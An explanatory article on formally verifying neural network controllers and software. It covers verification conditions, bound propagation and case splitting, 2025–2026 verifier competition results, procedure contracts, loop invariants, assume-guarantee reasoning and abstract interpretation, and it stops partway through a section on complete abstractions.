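# Verifying neural controllers piece by piece, and the precision lost between the pieces

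## Verification conditions, neural controllers and feedback loops

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given range. Testing can only sample that range. The field takes most of its ideas from program verification, which has the same aim for ordinary software. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) trace the field's beginnings to networks used as controllers in autonomous systems.

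An aircraft controlled by a neural network is too complicated to verify in one piece, so engineers prove facts about its parts and combine them. Where a part's exact behaviour would take too much computation to work out, they use a simpler approximation. Each approximation loses some information, and if too much is lost, the proof fails even though the system is safe.

### From programs to formulas

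A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do, usually of the form "for all inputs satisfying P, the output satisfies Q", where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for this form, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Alan Turing had already used this style of proof in 1949, when he verified a factorial routine by proving a small lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that proofs of programs still follow that pattern.

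For the assignment r := x + 1 with postcondition r ≤ 1, substituting x + 1 for r in the postcondition gives x + 1 ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0. Edsger Dijkstra called this the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the input that still guarantees the postcondition. Any precondition that implies it also guarantees the postcondition. The triple {x ≤ 0.1} r := x + 1 {r ≤ 1}, one of Albarghouthi's examples, therefore holds only if x ≤ 0.1 implies x ≤ 0. That implication is a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. It contains only arithmetic, with no reference to the program. Here it is false, and x = 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives r = 1.1.

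The same translation works for a neural network, because a feed-forward network is a program without loops. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). For a ReLU neuron with output h, Albarghouthi writes two implications: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0. Joining these with the equations for all the weighted sums gives a formula N(x, y) that is true exactly when y is the network's output on x. Its length grows only linearly with the network. The triple {P(x)} y := f(x) {Q(y)} then has the verification condition

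P(x) ∧ N(x, y) ⇒ Q(y).

An implication fails only where its left side is true and its right side false. So the property holds for every input exactly when

P(x) ∧ N(x, y) ∧ ¬Q(y)

has no solution, or in the logicians' word is unsatisfiable. Verifiers work on this second form: the input constraint, the network's equations and the negated output constraint, all at once. Any solution is a counterexample.

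In practice, the constraints on inputs and outputs go into a file in a query language called VNN-LIB, and the network goes into a separate file. The query describes a counterexample, so the answer "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to negate it by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues list as a nuisance. A more serious gap was that the first version of the language could not declare number types, so solvers could reason about real numbers even though the deployed network runs on rounded ones. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit types, a formal semantics and support for several networks in one query.

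### Controller, plant and loop

A controller reads measurements of a physical system, called the plant, and chooses an action. A neural controller is a neural network that does this. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, and scores five advisories: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict". The controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

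The engineers who designed the software wrote its first properties. Under one, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500 if the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. Under another, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

These are open-loop specifications. They concern one evaluation of the network and leave out where the aircraft go next. In flight, the advisory turns the aircraft, the geometry changes, and the network runs again on the new measurements. Controller and plant together, each acting on the other at every step, form a closed loop. If s is the state of the plant, f the controller and g the plant's law of motion, then

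s(t+1) = g(s(t), f(s(t))).

Applying this rule to every member of a set R(0) of possible initial states gives R(1), the set of all states the system can be in after one step. Repeating this gives R(2), R(3) and so on. These are the reachable sets. A closed-loop specification typically requires that no reachable set contains an unsafe state, either up to some time limit or for ever.

Neither kind of specification implies the other. For example, suppose a cart's position on a track changes by exactly the controller's output at each step, and an open-loop property requires the output to be negative whenever the position is 1 or more. A network that outputs −10 at position 1 satisfies the property but moves the cart to −9, which may be past a wall. Another network might violate the property only at positions the cart never reaches, and so do no harm.

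### Three verdicts

A checker is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if it can prove every true specification in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Real tools return one of three verdicts: proved, refuted (with a counterexample), or inconclusive.

Verdicts can be inconclusive because the checker runs out of time or because of over-approximation, which replaces a component's behaviour with a set that contains everything it can do and possibly some things it cannot. For example, the sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has no exact form in linear arithmetic, so Albarghouthi encloses its curve in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, the encoding allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. That includes the true pairs and many false ones, such as input 0.1 with output 0.7, when the real output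 is about 0.52. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden outputs, the network cannot produce any, and the proof holds. If the set does contain a forbidden output, it may come from a false pair, so the result is inconclusive. Using more and narrower boxes reduces the problem but makes the formula longer.

Under-approximation has the opposite strengths. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, samples inputs and then searches near those that give the most extreme outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developer's warning that SobolBox's "unsat" answers are high-confidence but unsound, because a search can miss a bad input. Its counterexamples are as reliable as any other verifier's, because anyone can check them by running the network.

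For ReLU networks, a tool can in principle be both sound and complete. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team behind PyRAT, a French verifier, makes this claim with the qualification that the tool will always reach a true or false result "given enough time".

### Bounds, triangles and case splits

The leading tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation passes the permitted input range through the network layer by layer and computes limits on each neuron's output. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose.

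A tiny network can show both. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let two hidden neurons each compute max(0, x), and let the output y be the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 0.25.

The crudest method propagates intervals. Each hidden neuron lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [−1, 1], and the result is inconclusive. The intervals do not capture that both neurons receive the same x.

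Linear bounds keep part of it. On the range [−1, 1] the graph of h = max(0, x) fits inside a triangle with three sides:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ x,  h ≤ (x + 1)/2.

This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Applying the upper side to the first neuron and the lower sides to the second gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x). The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, so y ≤ 0.5, which is half the interval bound but still too loose.

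Fast tools simplify further by bounding each neuron with one upper and one lower line. Any lower line h ≥ αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the slope affects how tight the final bound is. In the example, α = 0 and α = 1 both lead back to y ≤ 1, while α = 0.5 recovers the bound of 0.5. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025 and 2026, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks.

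No choice of slope brings the bound below 0.5, so the tool has to split. For x ≤ 0 both neurons output 0, and for x ≥ 0 both output x, so y is exactly 0 in both cases and the specification is proved. On a real network, branch and bound picks a neuron whose sign is still uncertain, or cuts the input range in two. It then computes new bounds for each half, discards the halves that now pass and keeps splitting the rest. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once the sign of every neuron is fixed, and a linear-programming solver can then decide each remaining case exactly.

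Splitting into cases also makes verification slow. If n neurons are uncertain, meaning that each could be on or off over the input range, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Albarghouthi notes that deciding formulas of this kind is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. SAT ReLU, one of the competition's benchmarks, illustrates the difficulty by encoding logic puzzles as networks with a single hidden layer, so that a counterexample to the specification is a solution to the puzzle. Typical problems are much easier, because a neuron that is always on or always off over the input range needs no split. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, uses networks deliberately rewritten to compute the same function with more uncertain neurons.

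Plants are worse than networks in this respect because their laws of motion often contain products, sines and cosines. The best known exact methods for formulas with polynomials are doubly exponential in the worst case. If the formulas can also contain functions such as cosine, no algorithm can decide all of them.

Memory is a separate limit. The fastest tools run on graphics processors, and ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition ran on a machine whose card has 24 gigabytes. Linear bounds need a lot of memory. For a layer of 10,000 neurons above an image of 150,528 pixel values, a full table of lower bounds alone has 1.5 billion coefficients, or about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Tools use the regular structure of image networks to avoid storing such tables in full, but every case in a split also needs its own bounds, and the hardware is fast because it processes many cases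 at once. Agate, one of the entrants, had to process fewer cases at once for the large models.

### What open-loop verifiers could do in 2026

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

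The 94% depends on the mix of instances. Nearly a third come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those; it solved 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that looks for a counterexample, computes bounds once and never splits, solved 46%. However, the designers of several image benchmarks had made them harder by removing the instances that basic bound propagation could already prove.

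The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks, from the figures that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve (safety certificates for control) | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a quadrotor) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
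| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binarised networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved every instance on the largest network, VGG-16, though some of those specifications let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but account for more than a third of the instances α,β-CROWN left unsolved. They contain operations other than ReLU that are hard to enclose tightly. No tool proved any specification on the traffic-sign networks, where most layers have only +1 and −1 as weights. Training also affects difficulty. A new benchmark of image networks trained to be provable includes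 instances on which α,β-CROWN had already run for 1,000 seconds without an answer, and in the competition it solved 38 of the 60 instances.

In the report, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, got full marks on the vision-transformer benchmark. It reported all 200 instances as proved, and no other tool produced a counterexample. This result is probably weaker than it looks. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all instances with findable counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The 200 proofs may be correct, but the score doesn't establish that they are. On two other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results.

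The same weakness affects every "proved" in the competition. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer. It loses 150 for a wrong "proved", but only if a rival produces a counterexample, which since 2026 must satisfy the input constraint with no numerical tolerance. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty, including α,β-CROWN, which received one. Agate received 955, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make tools supply a checkable proof with each "unsat".

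Verification results for neural controllers are mostly good. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. These problems originally took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. Benchmarks that include the plant are harder. Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU build a model of the plant into the network file, so a question about the feedback loop becomes a question about one larger network. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of its true specifications, and no other tool proved any.

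## How program verifiers divide a proof

Program verifiers divide a proof in five main ways: by the parts of its specification, by cases, at procedure calls, at loops, and between components that run at the same time. Dividing by specification or by case loses nothing, because the small proofs together are equivalent to the large one. The other divisions replace some of the code with a short description of it, and the rest of the proof cannot use anything the description leaves out.

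### Splitting the specification or the inputs

If a specification has two requirements, Q₁ and Q₂, a verifier can prove them separately, since {P} C {Q₁ ∧ Q₂} holds exactly when {P} C {Q₁} and {P} C {Q₂} both hold. For ACAS Xu, "strong left has the lowest of the five scores" splits into four comparisons, one with each other advisory.

A case split divides the inputs. For any condition B, {P} C {Q} holds exactly when {P ∧ B} C {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} C {Q} both hold. Branch and bound applies this rule repeatedly. A split can recover precision that an approximate tool has lost, as it did for the network with two identical neurons.

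However, every small proof still covers the whole of C. To handle less code at a time, a verifier has to divide the program itself.

### Procedure contracts

A contract specifies what a procedure may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. The verifier checks the procedure's body against the contract once and uses the contract in place of the body at every call.

Take a procedure abs that computes the absolute value of x:

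if x ≥ 0 then r := x else r := −x

Suppose the contract guarantees only that r ≥ 0, which the body satisfies. A caller runs r := abs(x) and needs r·r = x·x afterwards. The caller's verification condition is

r ≥ 0 ⇒ r·r = x·x.

This is false, and x = 3, r = 5 is a counterexample. The real procedure returns 3 for the input 3, so the program is correct and the proof fails anyway. Now add "r = x or r = −x" to the contract. The body satisfies the stronger contract, with one case for each branch, and the caller's condition becomes

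r ≥ 0 ∧ (r = x ∨ r = −x) ⇒ r·r = x·x,

which is true because x and −x have the same square. The code is the same as before. The added clause makes the contract relational: it ties the output to the input, whereas r ≥ 0 only limits the output's range. A caller that took the square root of r would have needed only r ≥ 0, so a contract can be strong enough for one caller and too weak for another.

The contract also needs an assumption about x. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest integer is −2,147,483,648, and its positive counterpart does not fit in the type, so the body cannot guarantee r ≥ 0 for that input. A precondition must exclude this value, and every caller must then prove that its x does not equal it.

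A verifier could avoid the loss by replacing each call with a copy of the called procedure's body, but this can greatly increase the amount of code to verify. If each procedure calls the next one twice, ten levels of calls produce 1,024 copies of the last body, and the copying never ends for a recursive procedure.

With contracts, a failed proof may mean that the code is wrong or that a contract is too weak. *A Verifying Compiler* (Leino and Schulte, 2007) describes this in Spec#, a Microsoft research language that adds preconditions and postconditions to C#. The Spec# compiler reports failed proofs as error messages, and the programmer responds by correcting the program or its specifications.

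### Loop invariants

A loop may run any number of times, so a verifier cannot write out all its steps in one formula. It relies on a loop invariant I, a condition that holds whenever execution reaches the top of the loop. To prove {P} while B do C {Q}, it proves three things:

P ⇒ I,  {I ∧ B} C {I},  I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q.

The invariant I holds at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies the postcondition when the loop stops. The code after the loop can rely only on I and ¬B.

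For example, let i and s start at 0, let n be at least 0, and let the loop add 1 to i and 2 to s as long as i < n. The postcondition is s = 2n. The invariant i ≤ n holds at the start and after every pass, but when the loop ends it gives only i = n and nothing about s. Adding s = 2i to the invariant completes the proof. As with abs, the program was correct, but the description was too weak to prove it.

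The strongest loop invariant is the exact set of states that occur at the top of the loop. It would lose no precision, but no algorithm can compute it for every program, so in many tools the programmer writes the invariants. *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs* (Frade and Pinto, 2008) derives a generator of verification conditions from Hoare's logic and treats these invariants as an essential part of the generator's input.

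Invariants also limit the rule about splitting a specification into parts. Let x and y start at 1, and let a loop repeatedly run x := x + y and then y := x + y. Both x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 are always true, but a verifier that tried to prove each one alone would fail. Knowing only that x ≥ 0 before a pass doesn't guarantee x ≥ 0 after it, because y might be −5. Knowing only that y ≥ 0 fails in the same way, because x might be −5. If both conditions hold before a pass, both hold after it, so the verifier can prove them together.

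Splitting a proof into cases can make its invariants stronger. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop repeatedly adds d, which is either 1 or −1. If an invariant gives only a range for x and must cover both values of d, it is useless because x could be any integer. For d = 1 alone, the invariant is x ≥ 0. Leino and Logozzo (2005) automated this kind of split. In their technique, a theorem prover requests a stronger invariant only when the proof requires one, and the inference engine computes it for only a subset of the program's executions.

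Verifiers now also exchange invariants. In SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, a tool that reports a C program as correct can supply a "correctness witness", a file of invariants for a separate program, called a validator, to check. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that 61 verifiers and 16 validators took part for C, on 36,402 verification tasks. The newest witness format can also include function contracts, but the 2026 competition did not support them because too few tools could handle them. It also did not accept correctness witnesses in its reachability categories for arrays and floating-point numbers, which neural networks are built from. Even so, program verifiers are ahead of network verifiers here, since the organisers of VNN-COMP have so far only planned to require checkable proofs.

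### Keeping the formula short

Even without loops, a careless translation can produce an enormous formula. The weakest precondition of a conditional is

wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(C₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(C₂, Q)),

where wp stands for weakest precondition. Q appears twice on the right, once for each branch. A generator that works backwards through 20 conditionals in a row makes more than a million copies of the final postcondition.

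In 2001 Flanagan and Saxe published a translation in two stages that avoids this. The generator first gives each new value of a variable its own name, so that assignments turn into equations. It then describes each conditional once, as a choice between two sets of equations. If a program computes r := abs(x) and then replaces r by 10 whenever r exceeds 10, the condition for the postcondition r ≤ 10 is

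((x ≥ 0 ∧ r₁ = x) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ r₁ = −x)) ∧ ((r₁ > 10 ∧ r₂ = 10) ∨ (r₁ ≤ 10 ∧ r₂ = r₁)) ⇒ r₂ ≤ 10.

A third conditional would add one more bracket and leave the others as they are. The formula grows with the square of the program's size in the worst case, but almost linearly in practice. Saxe, Nelson and Flanagan explained why in a patent application they filed the same year. Once the assignments are gone, the generator no longer has to duplicate the instructions that follow a branch. Flanagan and Saxe built the method into the Extended Static Checker for Java, which could then check large methods that it could not check before.

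The compact formula is equivalent to the long one, so the translation loses no precision, but a solver may still have to work through every combination of branches. The formula N(x, y) for a ReLU network stays short because it already has this compact form, with a separate variable for each neuron.

### Finding the missing facts automatically

Predicate abstraction lets a tool find what a contract lacks, as a person did in the abs example. The tool picks a finite list of conditions, called predicates, and tracks only which ones are true. With m predicates there are at most 2ᵐ combinations at each point in the program, so a search through all of them ends even if the variables have infinitely many possible values. The abstraction is an over-approximation because each combination stands for every state that fits it.

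The usual way to choose the predicates is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Suppose that the only predicate for abs and its caller is r ≥ 0. The search finds a path to a violation of r·r = x·x: take the branch for x ≥ 0, arrive at r ≥ 0, and fail the check. The tool then tests this path against the real program by asking a solver about

x ≥ 0 ∧ r = x ∧ r·r ≠ x·x.

The formula has no solution, so the alarm is false. The tool extracts a new predicate, r = x, from the reason for the contradiction and searches again. The second search finds a false alarm through the other branch, so the tool adds r = −x. The next search finds no violation. The two new predicates are the facts that a person had to add to the contract.

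Refinement does not always end. Suppose a program sets x and y to 0, adds 1 to both any number of times in one loop, and then subtracts 1 from both in a second loop until x is 0. At the end, y is therefore always 0. A tool that refines its predicates from one false alarm at a time may add x = 1 and y = 1, then x = 2 and y = 2, and so on forever, even though the single predicate x = y would be enough for the proof.

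How often the tool approximates also matters. Early tools reduced the state to its predicates after every statement. In 2009 Dirk Beyer and colleagues introduced large-block encoding, which treats a whole stretch of code without loops as one exact formula and approximates only at the end of the stretch. For abs and its caller, that formula is

((x ≥ 0 ∧ r = x) ∨ (x < 0 ∧ r = −x)) ∧ r·r ≠ x·x.

The formula has no solution, so the proof succeeds immediately, without predicates or refinement. Using blocks also reduces the number of searches. Twenty conditionals in a row can create a million paths for a tool that works statement by statement, but they fit in a single block. However, each solver query is larger and harder. The same tradeoff arises in a feedback loop, where a verifier can check control steps one at a time or several as one block.

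### Components that run at the same time

Concurrent components are harder to separate than procedures, because each can affect the others at any moment. The number of combined states also grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states.

One approach describes everything outside a component with a single assumption. *Thread-Modular Verification For Shared-Memory Programs*, by Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer, presents a checker for which the programmer states how the threads of a program may interfere with one another. The checker then verifies each thread as if it were an ordinary sequential program.

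Assume-guarantee reasoning is the general form of this idea. The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also satisfies the property P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, use this rule for two components:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The symbol ∥ means the components run together. M₁ is safe if its surroundings satisfy A. M₂ satisfies A unconditionally, so the combination is safe.

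The rule is trivially complete because A can be an exact copy of M₂, but this saves no work, since the first check then covers the whole system. A useful assumption is much simpler than M₂ but still strong enough for M₁ to satisfy P. For finite-state components and safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, there is always a weakest assumption. It permits exactly the environments in which M₁ satisfies P, so using it loses nothing needed to prove P.

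Often, though, each component depends on the other. Proving that M₁ behaves well if M₂ does, and that M₂ behaves well if M₁ does, does not prove that both do, because the argument is circular. Suppose one component sets x equal to y and the other sets y equal to x, both instantly. If y is always 0 then x is always 0, and vice versa, but x and y could also both stay at 1 forever.

A delay and a starting point make the argument valid. If x and y both start at 0, and each component copies the other's value from one step earlier, then zeros up to step t guarantee zeros at step t + 1. By induction, both stay at 0. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, built the delay into the specification. A plain "if the environment satisfies E, the system satisfies M" still holds when the system breaks its guarantee first, provided the environment breaks its assumption later. They therefore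 require M to hold for at least one step longer than E. Filippidis, in *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, compares several variants and finds that circular dependence disappears only if the specifications have this kind of delay and no component's output depends on its current input. In a control loop, the plant provides the delay, because the controller's present action affects the plant's next state.

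Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that circular rules of a certain general kind cannot be both sound and complete, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note. Their own circular rule avoids this limit by using extra assumptions that appear only in the premises. For two components, the premises are that M₁ satisfies A₂ unconditionally, M₂ satisfies A₁ given A₂, and M₁ satisfies P given A₁. M₁ appears in two premises, but the first is proved without any assumption, so the rule needs no induction.

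Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply the same reasoning to invariants. For a system such as a distributed protocol, they infer a local invariant for each component, and the local invariants together form an invariant of the whole system. In two case studies, they found evidence that this can be faster than searching for one global invariant.

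### Learning the assumption

For a long time people wrote the assumptions by hand, which was difficult. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) reported in *You assume, we guarantee* that success on their large verification problems depended critically on building suitable abstract versions of the components. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the task with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata. An automaton here is a small diagram of states that determines which sequences of events are allowed.

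L* requires a way to check whether a particular sequence should be allowed and whether a proposed automaton is correct. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite system, can do both. It tests a sequence by running it against M₁, and it tests a proposed assumption A by checking the two premises of the rule.

Their example is a communication channel with two components. Input takes in an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate. L* first proposes an assumption that allows any number of sends and acknowledgements but no outputs. Checking Input under this assumption gives a counterexample with two inputs and no output between them: input, send, acknowledge, input. L* therefore rules out "send, acknowledge" and proposes a new automaton with two states,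 in which a send blocks acknowledgements until an output or a second send occurs. Allowing acknowledgements after a second send is harmless because Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between. Input is safe under this assumption and Output satisfies it, so the proof is complete.

If M₂ fails to satisfy a proposed assumption, the tool runs the sequence that violates it against M₁. If this leads to a violation of P, the error is real. Otherwise, the assumption was too strict, and L* loosens it. The procedure always ends because each proposal has more states than the one before, and if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals.

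The choice of events that the assumption may mention greatly affects its size and can cause false alarms. In another example, two clients share a resource through a server, and the property to prove is that they never use it at the same time. With all eight events at the boundary, L* learns an assumption with eight states. The four grant and cancellation events are enough, and with only those the assumption has three states. Leaving out the second client's cancellation as well causes a false alarm, because the sequence "grant to client 2, cancel, grant to client 1" then looks as if both clients hold the resource. A proof with too few events is still valid, but a reported violation may be false, so the tool starts with few events and adds more when it detects a false alarm.

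Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, later replaced L* with a method closer to CEGAR. The assumption is an over-approximation of M₂, so M₂ always satisfies it. The tool refines the assumption until it can prove that M₁ satisfies the property under it, or until it finds a real error.

### Whether dividing the system saves memory

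Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) ran the most thorough test of these methods in *Breaking up is hard to do*. They compared assume-guarantee reasoning, with automatically generated assumptions, against checking the whole system at once. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. A system of ten modules has 1,022 such divisions, counting each split twice because the rule treats M₁ and M₂ differently. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. The divided method could handle larger systems than the undivided one in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. They had already written in the 2006 conference version that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the approach.

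The study included four properties of Gas Station, a model of a self-service petrol station, and nine of Chiron, a model of a graphical user interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that learning did better than undivided checking on most of these 13 properties, with assumptions of one state. This probably does not contradict the main finding, because memory use grows so fast with size that even a large saving adds little to the size that can be checked. For one Chiron property, undivided checking needed 2.8 megabytes with four "artists", the model's repeated component, and 13.4 with five. A method that halved these figures still could not check five artists in the memory that undivided checking needs for four.

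Păsăreanu and colleagues ran their own comparison on some of the harder properties from the study and on models of NASA software. They gave each run 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory. The table shows results for the largest systems, and its "learning" results include adding events gradually.

| System | Learning: memory, time | Undivided: memory, time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 47 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
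| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | did not finish | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars rover, 5 users | 19.0 MB, 35 s | 14.2 MB, 28 s |
| Mars rover, 6 users | 47.1 MB, 92 s | ran out of memory |

Learning was clearly better only on the largest rover model. In the other cases it was slower, sometimes more than fifty times slower, and saved only a modest amount of memory. Without adding events gradually, it finished only one of the 16 cases in this comparison.

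Some systems do divide well. Giannakopoulou's slides on this research at NASA, *Automating Compositional Verification*, describe a model of spacecraft docking with control software, a state estimator and four types of sensor. Checking the whole model at once ran out of memory after more than 13 million states, while the divided check finished in seconds and never explored more than 60,000 states at once. She calls the techniques "not a panacea" and says that they perform well when the assumptions are small and involve few events. The Cobleigh study tried every possible division, which would be impractical for an ordinary user, so it is strong evidence that many systems have no such convenient division.

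### From procedures to layers

A verifier can split the specification or the inputs for a neural network exactly as it does for a program. Refinement also works, since the verifier can start with loose bounds on a hidden layer and tighten them when the proof fails. L* does not apply directly because it learns from sequences of events drawn from a finite list, while the signals between layers are vectors of numbers.

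Contracts are the hardest to transfer to neural networks. The person who strengthened the contract for abs knew that the procedure was supposed to compute an absolute value. A hidden layer has no such purpose, because training adjusts its weights to improve the output of the whole network. No document states what the layer should guarantee to the next one, so a tool has to compute the contract from the weights and use other criteria to choose where to cut the network. The method in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* looks for narrow points in the network and for the largest pieces that an existing verifier can handle.

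Layers also tend to pass a lot of information to each other. The clients and server in the example above need only four events in their assumption, but a layer of 10,000 neurons passes 10,000 numbers to the next layer, which may depend on how those numbers are related.

The boundary between a controller and its plant is much more like the boundary between two procedures. The ACAS Xu controller takes five measurements and outputs one advisory. Each of these has a name and a physical meaning, so an engineer can write down what the controller should guarantee and what it may assume about the aircraft.

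## What precision is lost at a boundary, and when none is

A verifier that checks two components separately uses an over-approximation of the first one's outputs as the second one's inputs, so the second proof must also cover inputs that never occur. Abstract interpretation, a theory of approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, defines this loss of precision exactly and gives the condition under which it is zero.

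### The best correct approximation

An abstract domain is a fixed stock of simple descriptions, such as all intervals or all boxes. Two functions connect it to sets of states. Abstraction, written α, maps a set to the most precise description that covers it. Concretisation, written γ, maps a description back to the set of all states that fit it. With intervals of integers, α({1, 2, 5}) = [1, 5] and γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, so the round trip adds 3 and 4. For every set S and description a, the two functions must satisfy

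α(S) ≤ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ means "at least as precise as".

Let f be the function a component computes, applied to whole sets of inputs. Its best correct approximation is

fᴬ(a) = α(f(γ(a))).

This runs the component on every state that a describes and returns the tightest description of the results. Every other sound approximation of f in the same domain is at least as loose.

In *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations*, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2009) work this out for the instruction that adds 1 to an integer. Their domain has four descriptions: "0", "at most 0", "at least 0" and "any integer". The best approximation maps "0" to "at least 0", because the result is 1 and no tighter description covers 1. It maps "at most 0" to "any integer", because the result could be negative or 1. The other two descriptions map to themselves. A smaller domain with only "at least 0"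 and "any integer" gives the same results for every set of inputs, so the two extra descriptions add nothing for this instruction, and a more detailed contract is not always more useful.

### Best approximations do not compose

A verifier can use the best approximation at every boundary and still get a poor approximation of the whole system. Take the square [−1, 1]², and let the domain be boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest box around it is [−√2, √2]². Rotating this box by another 45 degrees gives a diamond with corners at distance 2, and the smallest box around that is [−2, 2]².

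But two turns of 45 degrees make one turn of 90 degrees, which maps the original square onto itself. The true set therefore still has an area of 4, while the box around it has an area of 16. Each box was the tightest possible, but the second turn also rotated the corners of the first box, which no point of the square reaches. After eight turns, a full circle, the box is [−16, 16]².

The result therefore depends on both what the system computes and where the verifier divides it. In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) make the same point about programs, where the quality of an abstract interpretation depends on how the code is written.

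Now suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. The state never gets further than √2 from the centre, so the claim "x never exceeds 2" is true. As with a program loop, the usual proof needs an inductive invariant, one that every step preserves. No bounded box around the square is inductive, because part of the rotated box always falls outside the original. Ranzato (2020) proved in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* that a domain contains an inductive invariant that proves a property exactly when the best approximation of the system in that domain proves it. If the best analysis with boxes fails, a cleverer search through boxes will fail too, and the verifier needs another shape. Here a regular octagon with corners at distance √2 from the centre works, because a 45-degree turn maps it onto itself.

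### The condition for losing nothing

Write ρ(S) for γ(α(S)), the set that comes back from the round trip. An abstraction is complete for f if every set S satisfies

ρ(f(ρ(S))) = ρ(f(S)).

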